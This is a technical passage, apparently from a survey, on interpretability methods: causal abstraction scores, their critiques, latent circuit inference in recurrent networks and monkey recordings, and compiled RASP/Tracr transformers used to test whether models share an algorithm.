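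Even a perfect score can be misleading about what a variable represents. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. Their program had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car", and the program reached an IIA of 1.00. They then trained a second rotation to find the individual words within that variable's coordinates, and it scored up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words, and copying both has the same effect as copying the relation between them. The same test on the network that compares pairs of objects scored about 0.5, so that network seems to store whether the objects are equal.

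Wu and colleagues claim that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only correct one. Later critics have questioned the value of even this qualified claim on three grounds.

### Matching any network to any program

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the alignment map doesn't have to be a rotation. They prove that any program for a task then matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

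- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same hidden vector.
- In every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the program's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The match covers every intervention that uses values from real inputs, as interchange interventions do.

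Roughly, the map itself does the program's computation. Since every input has its own hidden vector, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the vector, run the program on it and write the program's variables into separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can compute the program's answer from those coordinates and output a hidden vector that makes the network produce that answer. The resulting perfect score gives no information about how the network reaches its own answers.

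To see whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. They again used the task with two pairs of objects, with 1.28 million training swaps. The match to the two-verdict program deteriorated in the third layer with a rotation but was nearly perfect in every layer with this more flexible map, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. The flexible map also achieved a match of more than 80% on a network with random weights.

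Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on language models with sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The program has one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the person giving is the one named first. They used four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and swapped half the coordinates in a middle layer. Only the two larger models had learned the task, yet the flexible map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. The score of a rotation rose with the model's accuracy.

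Training may fail to find a map that exists in theory. For the program that stores the first object, the theorem guarantees a perfect match, but the flexible map stayed at about 50%. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it fitted more than 99% of them, but when trained on the full set, it fitted no more than 55% of its training swaps. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for the complicated function it needed to learn.

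These results lead to the dilemma in the title. Researchers who allow only a rotation may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way, but if they allow any map, a match is guaranteed and therefore uninformative. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow between these extremes.

### Several programs for one network

The second criticism applies even to simple maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One of these networks computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons.

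In one approach, they searched for circuits that compute XOR without the rest of the network, and then for logical operations that fit each circuit's neurons. Many circuits worked perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. In the other, they started from a program and looked for neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tested only two programs, and both achieved an IIA of 1 in several places in the same network.

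A network that allows two interpretations is easy to build. In one example, the first hidden neuron computes $h_1 = n$, the number of true inputs, the second computes $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3-2n)$, and the output is $6-3h_1-2h_2$.

| True inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

We can read the first neuron as "at least one" and the second as "not both", with the output requiring both conditions to be true. We can also read them as "both" and "neither", with the output requiring both conditions to be false. Both readings fit every input.

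A swap can distinguish the two readings. If one input is true and we copy the first neuron from a run with no true inputs, the output becomes 6 − 0 − 2 = 4, which we can count as true. The first reading predicts "false" because the swap makes "at least one" false, while the second predicts "true" because "both" was false in each run. Méloux and colleagues' result is more troubling because swaps did not distinguish between the competing readings.

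Some of this multiplicity is harmless. Méloux and colleagues count the same program in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may copy a value from one place to another, as Alpaca seems to do. Two different programs that both score perfectly are a more serious problem, because a researcher who tried only one would have no warning that the other exists. Méloux and colleagues discuss no longer requiring a unique explanation, only one that can be used to predict or control the network. This may be enough for someone who wants to steer the answer to a price check, but it weakens the claim that the network runs the same algorithm as the known model.

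### An edit that works through a dormant pathway

The third criticism is that the edit itself, swapping a subspace, can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023).

A network with three hidden neurons illustrates this. On the input $x$, the neurons $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The first neuron contains the input but has no effect on the output. Changing the second would change the output, but its value is always 0, so only the third passes the input to the output.

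Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher swaps only the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0), which lies halfway between the first two neurons. The difference between the hidden vectors along this direction is (2, 2, 0), so the base vector becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what we would expect if the direction stored the input. The same calculation works for any two inputs, so IIA is perfect. But the edit made the second neuron nonzero, though it is always 0 in normal use, and left the third unchanged.

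Swapping a larger part of the network can expose this problem. If we copy the first two neurons in full from the source, the hidden vector is (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, even though the swap includes the direction that seemed to control the output. Several researchers from the Alpaca study published a reply to Makelov and colleagues in 2024, so how much this problem matters in practice remains disputed.

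### How well the replies work

Limiting the map to rotations deals with the proof, since a rotation can't run an arbitrary program. Some empirical evidence supports this limit. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But the paper mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, and a search restricted to rotations could easily miss such variables. Sutter and colleagues add that a method that assumes representations are linear can't establish whether they are.

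Rotations can also exploit accidental structure in a network if it is wide enough. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on random networks with a 16-number input. IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small and rose once it was far larger than the input. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations' scores generally track the model's accuracy, but some rotations scored higher than the model itself, which they take as a sign that a rotation can learn part of the task. This makes the scores above Alpaca's own accuracy look less reassuring.

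A better reply to the proof is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the flexible map failed on the untrained Pythia model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and a rotation scored reasonably well. This test, reported in their appendix, separates real structure from memorised structure without requiring a linear map. Changing the prompts also separated the two for Alpaca, since the random LLaMA failed on all the changed prompts.

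New inputs don't help with non-uniqueness, however. Méloux and colleagues could check all four possible XOR inputs, and multiple explanations still fit. New inputs don't expose a dormant pathway either, because the misleading edit in the three-neuron example works for every input.

Random networks are best used as a baseline. If a map matches a program equally well to a trained and an untrained network, as the flexible map did with Pythia when the names overlapped, its score is not evidence of what training produced. A large gap between the two networks' scores suggests that training produced the structure the map relies on, but it doesn't show that only this program fits, or that the network uses this structure when it runs unedited.

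The proof is the least worrying of the three objections to Wu and colleagues' result, because they used rotations, tested them on new prompts and compared them with a random model. They also compared four programs, which rules out two specific rivals but not the many others they didn't test. None of these tests rules out a dormant pathway.

### Combining partial programs

An IIA of 0.86 could mean that Alpaca follows the program on most inputs and does something else on the rest, or that the program is wrong in a way that rarely shows. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this by allowing different programs for different inputs.

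They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an older language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Their programs stored one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the full sum. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were available separately, and by layer 11 only the full sum was. Between those layers, the programs that stored a single number or a partial sum all fitted imperfectly. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because the model processes text from left to right, so the third number isn't available when it processes the second.

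The program that stores only the full sum had a perfect IIA in every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial because swapping the full sum amounts to swapping the answer. To keep such programs from ranking highest, they measure a hypothesis's strength as the share of inputs that it assigns to a non-trivial program.

For each program, they test swaps between all pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs and rank the inputs by how often the swaps succeed. They add inputs to a group in this order while the group's average IIA stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its program and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combinations of programs covered more inputs than any single program. At 0.8, combining programs made no difference.

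The advantage of combining programs was clearest on a second task with 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". When the required IIA was 1, single programs covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

Pîslar and colleagues' approach makes an average score more informative, because it shows which inputs a program accounts for. But it doesn't resolve the other objections, and allowing combinations of programs increases the number of hypotheses that can fit the same network. The method also chooses the inputs after scoring them, so some of the improvement comes from selection. A stricter test would predict from the input alone which program the network will follow before making the swap.

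## A small circuit fitted to a recurrent network

Wu and colleagues wrote their programs before searching Alpaca for matching parts, but researchers can also derive the known model from the opaque one. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) choose how many nodes a small circuit has and what each node stands for, then fit the connections to the activity of a larger recurrent network. The result, which they call a latent circuit, is easy to follow because it has only eight nodes, each with a known role. But since the circuit is fitted to the large network's activity, a good fit is weak evidence about the mechanism. The stronger test is to change a connection in the circuit, translate the change into the large network's weights, and see whether the circuit and the network make the same new errors.

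### Eight nodes for fifty neurons

Neuroscientists also give this task to monkeys. A cue indicates whether colour or motion matters on the current trial, and then a stimulus with both appears. The correct choice is right for red and left for green if colour matters, and the direction of movement if motion matters. If the cue indicates motion and the stimulus is red but moves left, the correct choice is left.

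The opaque model has 50 neurons, of which 40 excite the neurons they connect to and ten inhibit them. It receives six inputs: two for the context and one each for left, right, red and green. Its activity $y$ changes over time according to

$$\dot y=-y+f(W_{\text{rec}}\,y+W_{\text{in}}u),$$

where $u$ is the input and $f$ is the ReLU function. After training, the network makes the right choices, but its 2,500 recurrent weights $W_{\text{rec}}$ show no obvious pattern.

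The latent circuit has two nodes for context, two for colour, two for motion and two for choice. Their activity $x$ follows an equation of the same form, with far fewer weights:

$$\dot x=-x+f(w_{\text{rec}}\,x+w_{\text{in}}u),\qquad z=w_{\text{out}}x,\qquad y=Qx.$$

Here $z$ is the output that gives the choice. Column $q_i$ of the embedding $Q$ is the pattern of activity across the 50 neurons that represents node $i$. The columns are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others), so multiplying $y$ by $Q^{\top}$ recovers $x$.

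Suppose a network has four neurons. A context node has the pattern (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and a colour node has the pattern (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6). If the context node is at 1 and the colour node is at 0.5, the neurons' activity is (0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3). In a real fit, the patterns can overlap, so a single neuron may respond to context, colour and choice at once.

Langdon and Engel fit $Q$ and the circuit's weights together by minimising

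$$L=\sum_{k,t}\lVert y-Qx\rVert_2+\lVert z-w_{\text{out}}x\rVert_2$$

over trials $k$ and time steps $t$. The circuit therefore has to reproduce both the activity and the choices. It accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity on test trials.

The fitted connections are easy to interpret. The nodes for red and rightward motion excite the right-choice node, and the nodes for green and leftward motion excite the left-choice node. The motion-context node inhibits both colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibits both motion nodes. The circuit thus suppresses an irrelevant stimulus before it can influence the choice. Neuroscientists had proposed similar mechanisms in hand-made circuits decades earlier.

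Langdon and Engel tested whether any circuit that solves the task must have this wiring. They shuffled the network's activity between trial conditions but kept the correct choices. Circuits fitted to the shuffled data still did the task, but their connections varied more, so the real activity must have constrained the wiring.

### How the two sets of weights are related

If $y=Qx$ holds at every moment, then $\dot y=Q\dot x$. Substituting both equations and multiplying by $Q^{\top}$ gives

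$$Q^{\top}f(W_{\text{rec}}Qx+W_{\text{in}}u)=f(w_{\text{rec}}x+w_{\text{in}}u).$$

The ReLU drops out wherever all of its inputs are positive. What remains is linear in $x$ and $u$, and matching the coefficients gives

$$Q^{\top}W_{\text{rec}}Q=w_{\text{rec}},\qquad Q^{\top}W_{\text{in}}=w_{\text{in}}.$$

The small circuit's connections are the large network's connections projected onto the eight patterns. The large network can have any amount of additional structure outside these patterns.

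The relation is only approximate, because the fit is imperfect. Matching coefficients also requires the equation to hold for a full range of states and inputs, but a simple task covers few of them. Langdon and Engel therefore checked the relation by computing $Q^{\top}W_{\text{rec}}Q$ from the trained weights and comparing it with the circuit's connections, which they had fitted without using those weights. The correlation was 0.89.

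### Translating a changed connection

The same relation shows how to make a change in the large network that corresponds to a change in the circuit.

1. Change the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ by an amount $c$, run the circuit and record its choices. These are the prediction.
2. Take the patterns $q_j$ and $q_i$ from the embedding.
3. Add the table $c\,q_iq_j^{\top}$ to the large network's recurrent weights.
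4. Run the large network on the same kinds of trial and compare its choices with the prediction.

The added weights drive the pattern for node $i$ in proportion to how strongly the pattern for node $j$ is present. Because the patterns are orthonormal, $Q^{\top}(c\,q_iq_j^{\top})Q$ has a single nonzero entry, $c$, at the position of the changed connection. The matrix $c\,q_iq_j^{\top}$ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one row.

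In the four-neuron example, suppose the context node inhibits the colour node with a weight of −0.9 and we want to weaken this to −0.4. The change is $c=0.5$, and the table changes four weights:

| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To neuron 3 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| To neuron 4 | +0.18 | +0.24 |

None of these four weights alone is the inhibitory connection. In the 50-neuron network, a single change in the circuit can slightly alter all 2,500 weights.

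### What happened to the choices

Langdon and Engel changed two kinds of connection and, in a separate test, stimulated the network's activity directly.

| Change | Predicted effect | Effect in the large network |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes | Colour sways choices on motion trials | As predicted |
| Weaken the excitation from the red node to the right-choice node | Fewer right choices on colour trials | As predicted |
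| Stimulate the pattern for rightward motion | More right choices on motion trials | As predicted |

The strongest part of the study is that the predictions were confirmed inside the opaque network. The first two changes also test more than an interchange intervention does, because they alter how one value affects another. They support the claim that context suppresses irrelevant stimuli along the patterns the circuit identifies. However, Langdon and Engel report the match as a similar change in the pattern of choices, not as a score like IIA.

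The circuit may still omit important connections. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that the dominant low-dimensional activity in its networks had a causal role, but other parts of the connectivity supported accuracy and adaptability. A circuit could therefore correctly predict which errors an edit causes without explaining the network's precision or its ability to adapt to new conditions.

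### Different networks, different circuits

Several programs can match one network equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found, so Langdon and Engel tested whether repeated fits agree. They trained 200 networks from different random starting points and fitted 100 circuits to each, keeping the ten that fitted best on test data. The best circuit's connections had an average correlation of 0.98 with those of the other nine. This is good evidence that the solution is unique among circuits of this form, but a circuit with different nodes might fit as well.

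Circuits varied about four times as much between networks as between fits to the same network, and they fell into three clusters. In the largest cluster, the connections were roughly symmetric. In the other two, context inhibited some sensory nodes more strongly, and stronger self-excitation in those nodes compensated for this. When Langdon and Engel took a circuit from one network and refitted only its embedding to another, the fit was significantly worse if the networks came from different clusters. In all three clusters, however, inhibition suppressed the irrelevant stimulus.

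Tolmachev and Engel (2025) later applied the method in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* to networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neurons, trained on a version of the same task. The ReLU and sigmoid networks again used inhibition. In the tanh networks, where each neuron's output levels off at −1 and 1, the context node instead pushed the nodes for the irrelevant stimulus so close to the upper limit that further input barely changed their output. The nodes for the relevant stimulus started near the lower limit, and a stimulus could lift them into the range where they respond.

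The fitted circuits accounted for 71–81% of the variance in the ReLU and sigmoid networks and 89–92% in the tanh networks. They also made different predictions for stimuli outside the training range, which Tolmachev and Engel confirmed by running the networks. A ReLU network, for instance, responded to irrelevant stimuli once they were strong enough. Changing only the activation function can therefore stop a finding from transferring.

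### Why a decoder gave a different picture

Earlier studies of this task concluded that neither trained networks nor the monkey brain suppress irrelevant stimuli much. These studies used correlation-based dimensionality reduction, which finds directions along which the activity varies with colour, motion, context or choice. Some researchers took the result to suggest that large networks solve the task in ways that small circuits can't.

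The two results can both be correct. Suppose one neuron drives the choice, and it tracks motion on motion trials but stays at zero on colour trials. A second neuron tracks motion on every trial but has no effect on the choice. A linear decoder that must report motion on all trials will read only the second neuron, because that neuron is enough for a perfect answer. Motion then seems equally strong in both contexts, although the motion signal that drives the choice disappears on colour trials.

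Langdon and Engel found the same thing in their network. They trained a linear decoder to report the motion, and activity along the decoder's direction represented motion with no noticeable suppression on colour trials. Stimulating the network along this direction had little effect on its choices, while equally strong stimulation along the circuit's motion direction shifted them. The decoder's direction carried information that the network mostly did not use, in what Grant calls the behavioural null space.

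The latent circuit avoids this because its motion nodes have to interact with the other nodes to produce the choices, whereas a decoder's directions only have to correlate with something in the task.

### The same method on monkey recordings

Langdon and Engel also fitted the circuit to existing recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, using 483 neurons from one and 323 from the other. The circuit accounted for 88% and 76% of the variance within the eight-dimensional space it selected, but that space captured only 11% and 7% of the variance in the recorded activity. The fitted circuits again suppressed irrelevant stimuli. Removing the connections between nodes and refitting the model eliminated most of the suppression, much as in the earlier studies.

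The researchers could not repeat the decisive checks on the monkeys. The recordings don't include the connections between neurons, so there was no $W_{\text{rec}}$ to compare with the circuit, and they had no way to alter those connections or stimulate the patterns. Instead, they examined trials on which the monkeys made mistakes. If suppression keeps the irrelevant stimulus from affecting the choice, it should be weaker on those trials, and it was. This supports the mechanism, but the evidence is only correlational.

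The ReLU nodes are another limitation. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so the circuit could not have represented the saturation mechanism that Tolmachev and Engel found in tanh networks. The fit to the monkey data therefore can't rule that mechanism out.

### A good fit with the wrong mechanism

A fitted model can reproduce recorded activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong mechanism. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, using networks they had built themselves so that they could compare each fitted model with the true mechanism.

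Their networks keep a running total of an input, which requires memory. Both follow the equation

$$\tau\dot z=-z+Jz+bu,$$

in which each neuron on its own forgets its input within roughly the time $\tau$. The networks overcome this in different ways.

One is a line attractor, in which a pattern of activity sustains itself through feedback. A pattern with feedback strength $\lambda$ (an eigenvalue of $J$) fades with a time constant of $\tau/(1-\lambda)$. In Qian and colleagues' network, one pattern had a strength of 0.999 and a time constant 1,000 times that of a single neuron, while the rest had a strength of 0.2 and a time constant 1.25 times that of a single neuron.

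The other network is a feedforward chain of activity patterns. No pattern sustains itself, and all the eigenvalues of $J$ are zero. Each pattern passes its activity to the next, so the input stays in the network until it reaches the end of the chain. The patterns can be spread across all the neurons, which hides the chain when neurons are examined individually.

A simplified version with discrete steps shows why the two systems are easy to confuse. The inputs are 2 at step 1 and 3 at step 3. One system adds them to a single value that sustains itself, and the other passes them along six stages and outputs the sum of the stages.

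| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining value | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum over the chain | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The two produce identical totals through step 6, but an intervention at step 4 distinguishes them one step later. Adding 1 to the self-sustaining value raises the total to 6 permanently. Adding 1 to the chain's last stage also raises the total to 6, but the total then returns to 5 at the next step, when the added activity leaves the chain.

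Qian and colleagues recorded 25 of the 500 neurons (5%) in each of their networks and fitted a linear model with five internal dimensions to each recording. Both models matched the recorded activity very well, and both were line attractors. A standard measure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the longest and second-longest memory times, and a score above 1 counts as an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so one pattern in each lasted more than 64 times as long as any other. The true chain would score 0 because all its memory times are the same.

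A model with only five dimensions is too small to contain a long chain, so it can retain the input for long enough only by sustaining it through feedback, even if the real network works differently.

### What researchers would have to observe

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Qian and colleagues analysed infinitely long recordings of linear networks under random noise, which drives activity in every direction. If the number of recorded neurons stays fixed while the chain grows, the fitted model still approaches a line attractor.

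The mistake depends on how the network is wired. Qian and colleagues prove that the fitted model won't overestimate memory times if the connectivity is "normal", which means roughly that patterns of activity don't feed into one another. They also prove that it recovers a symmetric line attractor even from a small share of the neurons, provided the network is close enough to a perfect one. Chains are not normal, and neither are many low-rank networks, which are popular models of the cortex. With 5% of the neurons recorded, the model fitted to a rank-2 network had a line attractor and the model fitted to a rank-3 network had a plane of slow activity, but the networks themselves had neither. Researchers usually fit a model to learn the connectivity, so they can't rely on knowing in advance that it is normal.

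Models fitted to nonlinear networks also showed false stable states and false oscillations. Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods on these networks, and all produced the wrong dynamics. In another test, they added 200 hidden neurons to the fitted model to stand in for the unrecorded ones, but this did not remove the problem.

Researchers can recover the true connectivity of these linear networks if they record every neuron for long enough, the noise drives all directions, and the fitted model is as large as the network. But they often choose the smallest number of dimensions that explains most of the variance, which for the chain would be at most two. A model that small would have a line attractor that the chain lacks, even if all 500 neurons were recorded.

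This criticism bears on the choice of eight nodes, which Langdon and Engel justify partly by noting that eight directions accounted for 97.9% of the variance in their network's activity. Qian and colleagues show that such a figure is weak evidence about mechanism. But Langdon and Engel's conclusion about the artificial network doesn't depend on the fit alone, because they recorded all 50 neurons, knew every input, compared the connections and confirmed the effects of their edits.

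The result for the monkeys is less secure, since a few hundred neurons are a tiny part of the prefrontal cortex. It may still be correct. Qian and colleagues did not test latent circuit inference, and their examples concern false memory mechanisms, not false inhibition. The latent circuit also has to produce the right choices, a requirement their fitted models did not have. To test whether this requirement protects against false mechanisms when most neurons are unobserved, researchers could hide most of the neurons in an artificial network with known weights and fit the circuit again.

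Later work supports the general warning. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that reconstructed dynamics can differ greatly from the true dynamics when researchers sample very few neurons, even if they know the equations that generated the activity. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) extends the concern to a single neuron, using the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic model of how a neuron fires. It argues that recovering the model's hidden states from current and voltage does not guarantee that a fitted model has the right mechanism.

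Information about the wiring can help a fitted model recover the true circuit. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish whose circuit was known. A model without constraints largely missed the connections from one group of neurons to another and relied instead on false connections within the second group. A model given a list of possible connections between the groups, but not their strengths, recovered their signs and the pattern of their strengths. It also tracked the true circuit after a perturbation, whereas the unconstrained model oscillated when it shouldn't have.

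Qian and colleagues regard direct perturbation as the obvious way to confirm an attractor, but they leave open how precisely it must target a pattern to distinguish a line attractor from a chain. Stimulation also interferes with the recording. In a study using electrodes in the human brain, *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) had to discard the signal at each active stimulation site because it was saturated. The paper proves that researchers can still identify the hidden dynamics, up to a linear change of coordinates and a shift, under certain assumptions, including that the data also contain periods without stimulation for every set of discarded electrodes.

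## Hand-written transformers and a test for a shared algorithm

Nobody knows the true mechanism in a monkey's prefrontal cortex, so researchers can't check the circuits they fit to it against that mechanism. With transformers, they can start from a known mechanism by writing a program and compiling it into a transformer's weights. They then train many other transformers to compute the same intermediate values. They can also use these networks to test a more ambitious approach, which tries to determine whether two models share an algorithm without working out what the algorithm is.

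### From a program to weights

The programs are written in RASP, a language that Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program operates on sequences with one value per token. It can apply the same rule to every value, such as multiplying it by three. An MLP does this kind of step in a transformer. To move information between tokens, the program makes a selector, a table of zeros and ones that marks which tokens each position reads from. It then averages the values at those tokens. An attention head does both steps, using its attention pattern as the selector.

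*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One of the paper's programs sorts a list of distinct numbers. It sorts the list 30, 10, 20 as follows.

1. For each number, count the smaller numbers in the list. The counts are 2, 0 and 1. These are also the numbers' positions in the sorted list, counting from 0.
2. For each position, select the number whose count equals that position. This gives the selector
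$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$
with one row per position.
3. Average the selected numbers in each row. Each row has only one, so the result is 10, 20, 30.

In the compiled transformer, the first attention layer and the first MLP do the counting, and the second attention layer moves the numbers.

To compile a program, Tracr builds a graph with one node per operation and lists the values each node could take, which are finite in number because the tokens and sequence length are limited. It then converts each node into either an attention head that applies the selector or an MLP that computes the operation, often with a lookup table. It arranges these blocks in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, the vector at each token that all layers read from and add to. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight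 matrices.

Someone who looks at a compiled transformer knows where every variable is and what it is for. The weights are regular enough that another network can often recover the program from them. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained such a network in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals.

A transformer that learns the same task from examples may not follow the program. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their RASP programs with those of trained transformers. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that the similarity varied. For reversing a string, the patterns matched only partially.

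### Many networks for one program

Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share dimensions, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled transformers more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but this leaves the unused components at zero.

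Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer and use the compiled one as the known model. The new transformer has more attention heads than the program needs. They match each head and MLP of the compiled transformer with a component in the same layer of the new one. They then use interchange intervention training so that swapping a matched component's value has the same effect on both transformers' outputs. The new transformer also has to do the task correctly without any intervention.

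These two requirements are not enough, because the unmatched components can still affect the output. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$ in a single step, and a network with three neurons outputs their sum. The matched neuron holds $3x+2$, and the other two hold $x$ and $-x$, so the output is always correct. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying the matched neuron from the source changes the output from 5 to 17, as the program predicts. But copying the neuron that holds $x$ changes the output from 5 to 9, although this neuron should not affect the output.

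Gupta and colleagues therefore add a third requirement, strictness, which means that the output must stay correct when they swap the value of an unmatched component. They trained their 16 main networks until all validation swaps, of both matched and unmatched components, gave the right result. Without strictness, some components outside the circuit had large effects. Even with it, an unmatched component can add a constant to the output, and it may start to matter on inputs unlike the training data.

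The full collection contains 86 networks, 85 of them from RASP programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 more programs with the same method, which yielded eight. For 21 of the others, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program did not compile within the time limit.

### Comparing families instead of single networks

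Two networks that run the same algorithm can have very different representations, as with the deep linear networks, so a single similarity score between them is weak evidence of whether they share an algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, compares families of networks instead. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and they call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

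Nobody can list all of these networks, but a researcher can sample them. Changing a component outside a model's circuit should not affect how the model does the task, so each such change produces a new version of the model with the same interpretation. The procedure, called Congruity, uses these versions.

1. Take two versions of the first model and two versions of the second.
2. Record the hidden representations of all four on the same inputs.
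3. Check whether a version of the first model is at least as close to its sibling (the other version of the same model) as it is to a version of the second model. If so, add 1 to a running count, $s$.
4. Do the same for a version of the second model.
5. Repeat this $n$ times and compute $1-|s/n-1|$.

Each round adds 0, 1 or 2 to the count, so with $n=100$ it ends somewhere between 0 and 200.

| Count $s$ after 100 rounds | How often the sibling is at least as close | Score |
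|---|---|---|
| 200 | Always | 0 |
| 150 | Three times in four | 0.5 |
| 100 | Half the time | 1 |
| 0 | Never | 0 |

If the two families are really one, the sibling has no advantage and each check is like a coin flip, so the count should be about 100. If the families are clearly separate, the sibling always wins and the count is 200.

The distance between two sets of representations $H_1$ and $H_2$ is

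$$d_{\text{repr}}=\max\Big(\min_{\lVert M\rVert\le1}\lVert MH_1-H_2\rVert,\ \min_{\lVert M\rVert\le1}\lVert H_1-MH_2\rVert\Big).$$

This is like running linear regression in both directions and taking the larger error. The condition $\lVert M\rVert\le1$ means the linear map cannot stretch any vector.

The score can hide a difference between the two models because it adds the results of two different checks. A count of 100 can come from 50 successes in each check, or from 100 in one and none in the other. The second case would arise if the first model's versions were almost identical and the second model's versions lay 3 units away from them, each in a different perpendicular direction. The second model's versions would then be about 4.2 units from one another, so every version of either model would be closer to the first model's versions than to the second's. The score would be 1 even though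 the two families would be easy to tell apart. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal this.

The versions must also differ from one another. If a model were compared with an exact copy of itself and the changes had no effect on the recorded representations, every distance would be 0. A tie counts in the sibling's favour, so the count would be 200 and the score would be 0.

### Six ways to recognise a permutation

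Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on models whose algorithms they knew. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. In a three-number version, the answer is yes for 3, 1, 2 and no for 1, 2, 2.

They wrote six RASP programs for this. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways. One checks whether neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One of these replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any count appears twice. The list 3, 1, 2 gives the counts 2, 0, 1, which are all different, and the list 1, 2, 2 gives 0, 1, 1, where 1 appears twice.

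For each program, they used Gupta and colleagues' method to train 100 transformers, with two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high when both models came from the same program and low otherwise. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Sun and Toneva suggest that the score could therefore also measure how similar two algorithms are. The 0.43 covers the whole four-by-four block of comparisons, so if that includes each sorting program's comparison with itself, the scores between different sorting programs averaged less than 0.43.

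The scores between different programs are the more informative part of this test. If both families in a comparison are samples from the same 100 networks, a high score follows from symmetry, whatever the representations are. The low scores between programs show that representations can distinguish six algorithms for one task even when the architectures vary widely. But the training forced particular components of these networks to carry the program's variables, which ordinary training doesn't do.

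### GPT-2 and Pythia

The next test used existing language models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The task was indirect-object identification, which Sutter and colleagues also used. The model has to name the person who receives something, such as Juana after "Kristi gave it to". Merullo and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for this task. Tigges and colleagues had found that Pythia models of different sizes also share a circuit, but it differs from the one in GPT-2.

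Sun and Toneva made ten versions of each model. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the outputs those heads gave when the two names in the sentence were swapped. They then compared representations on 200 sentences.

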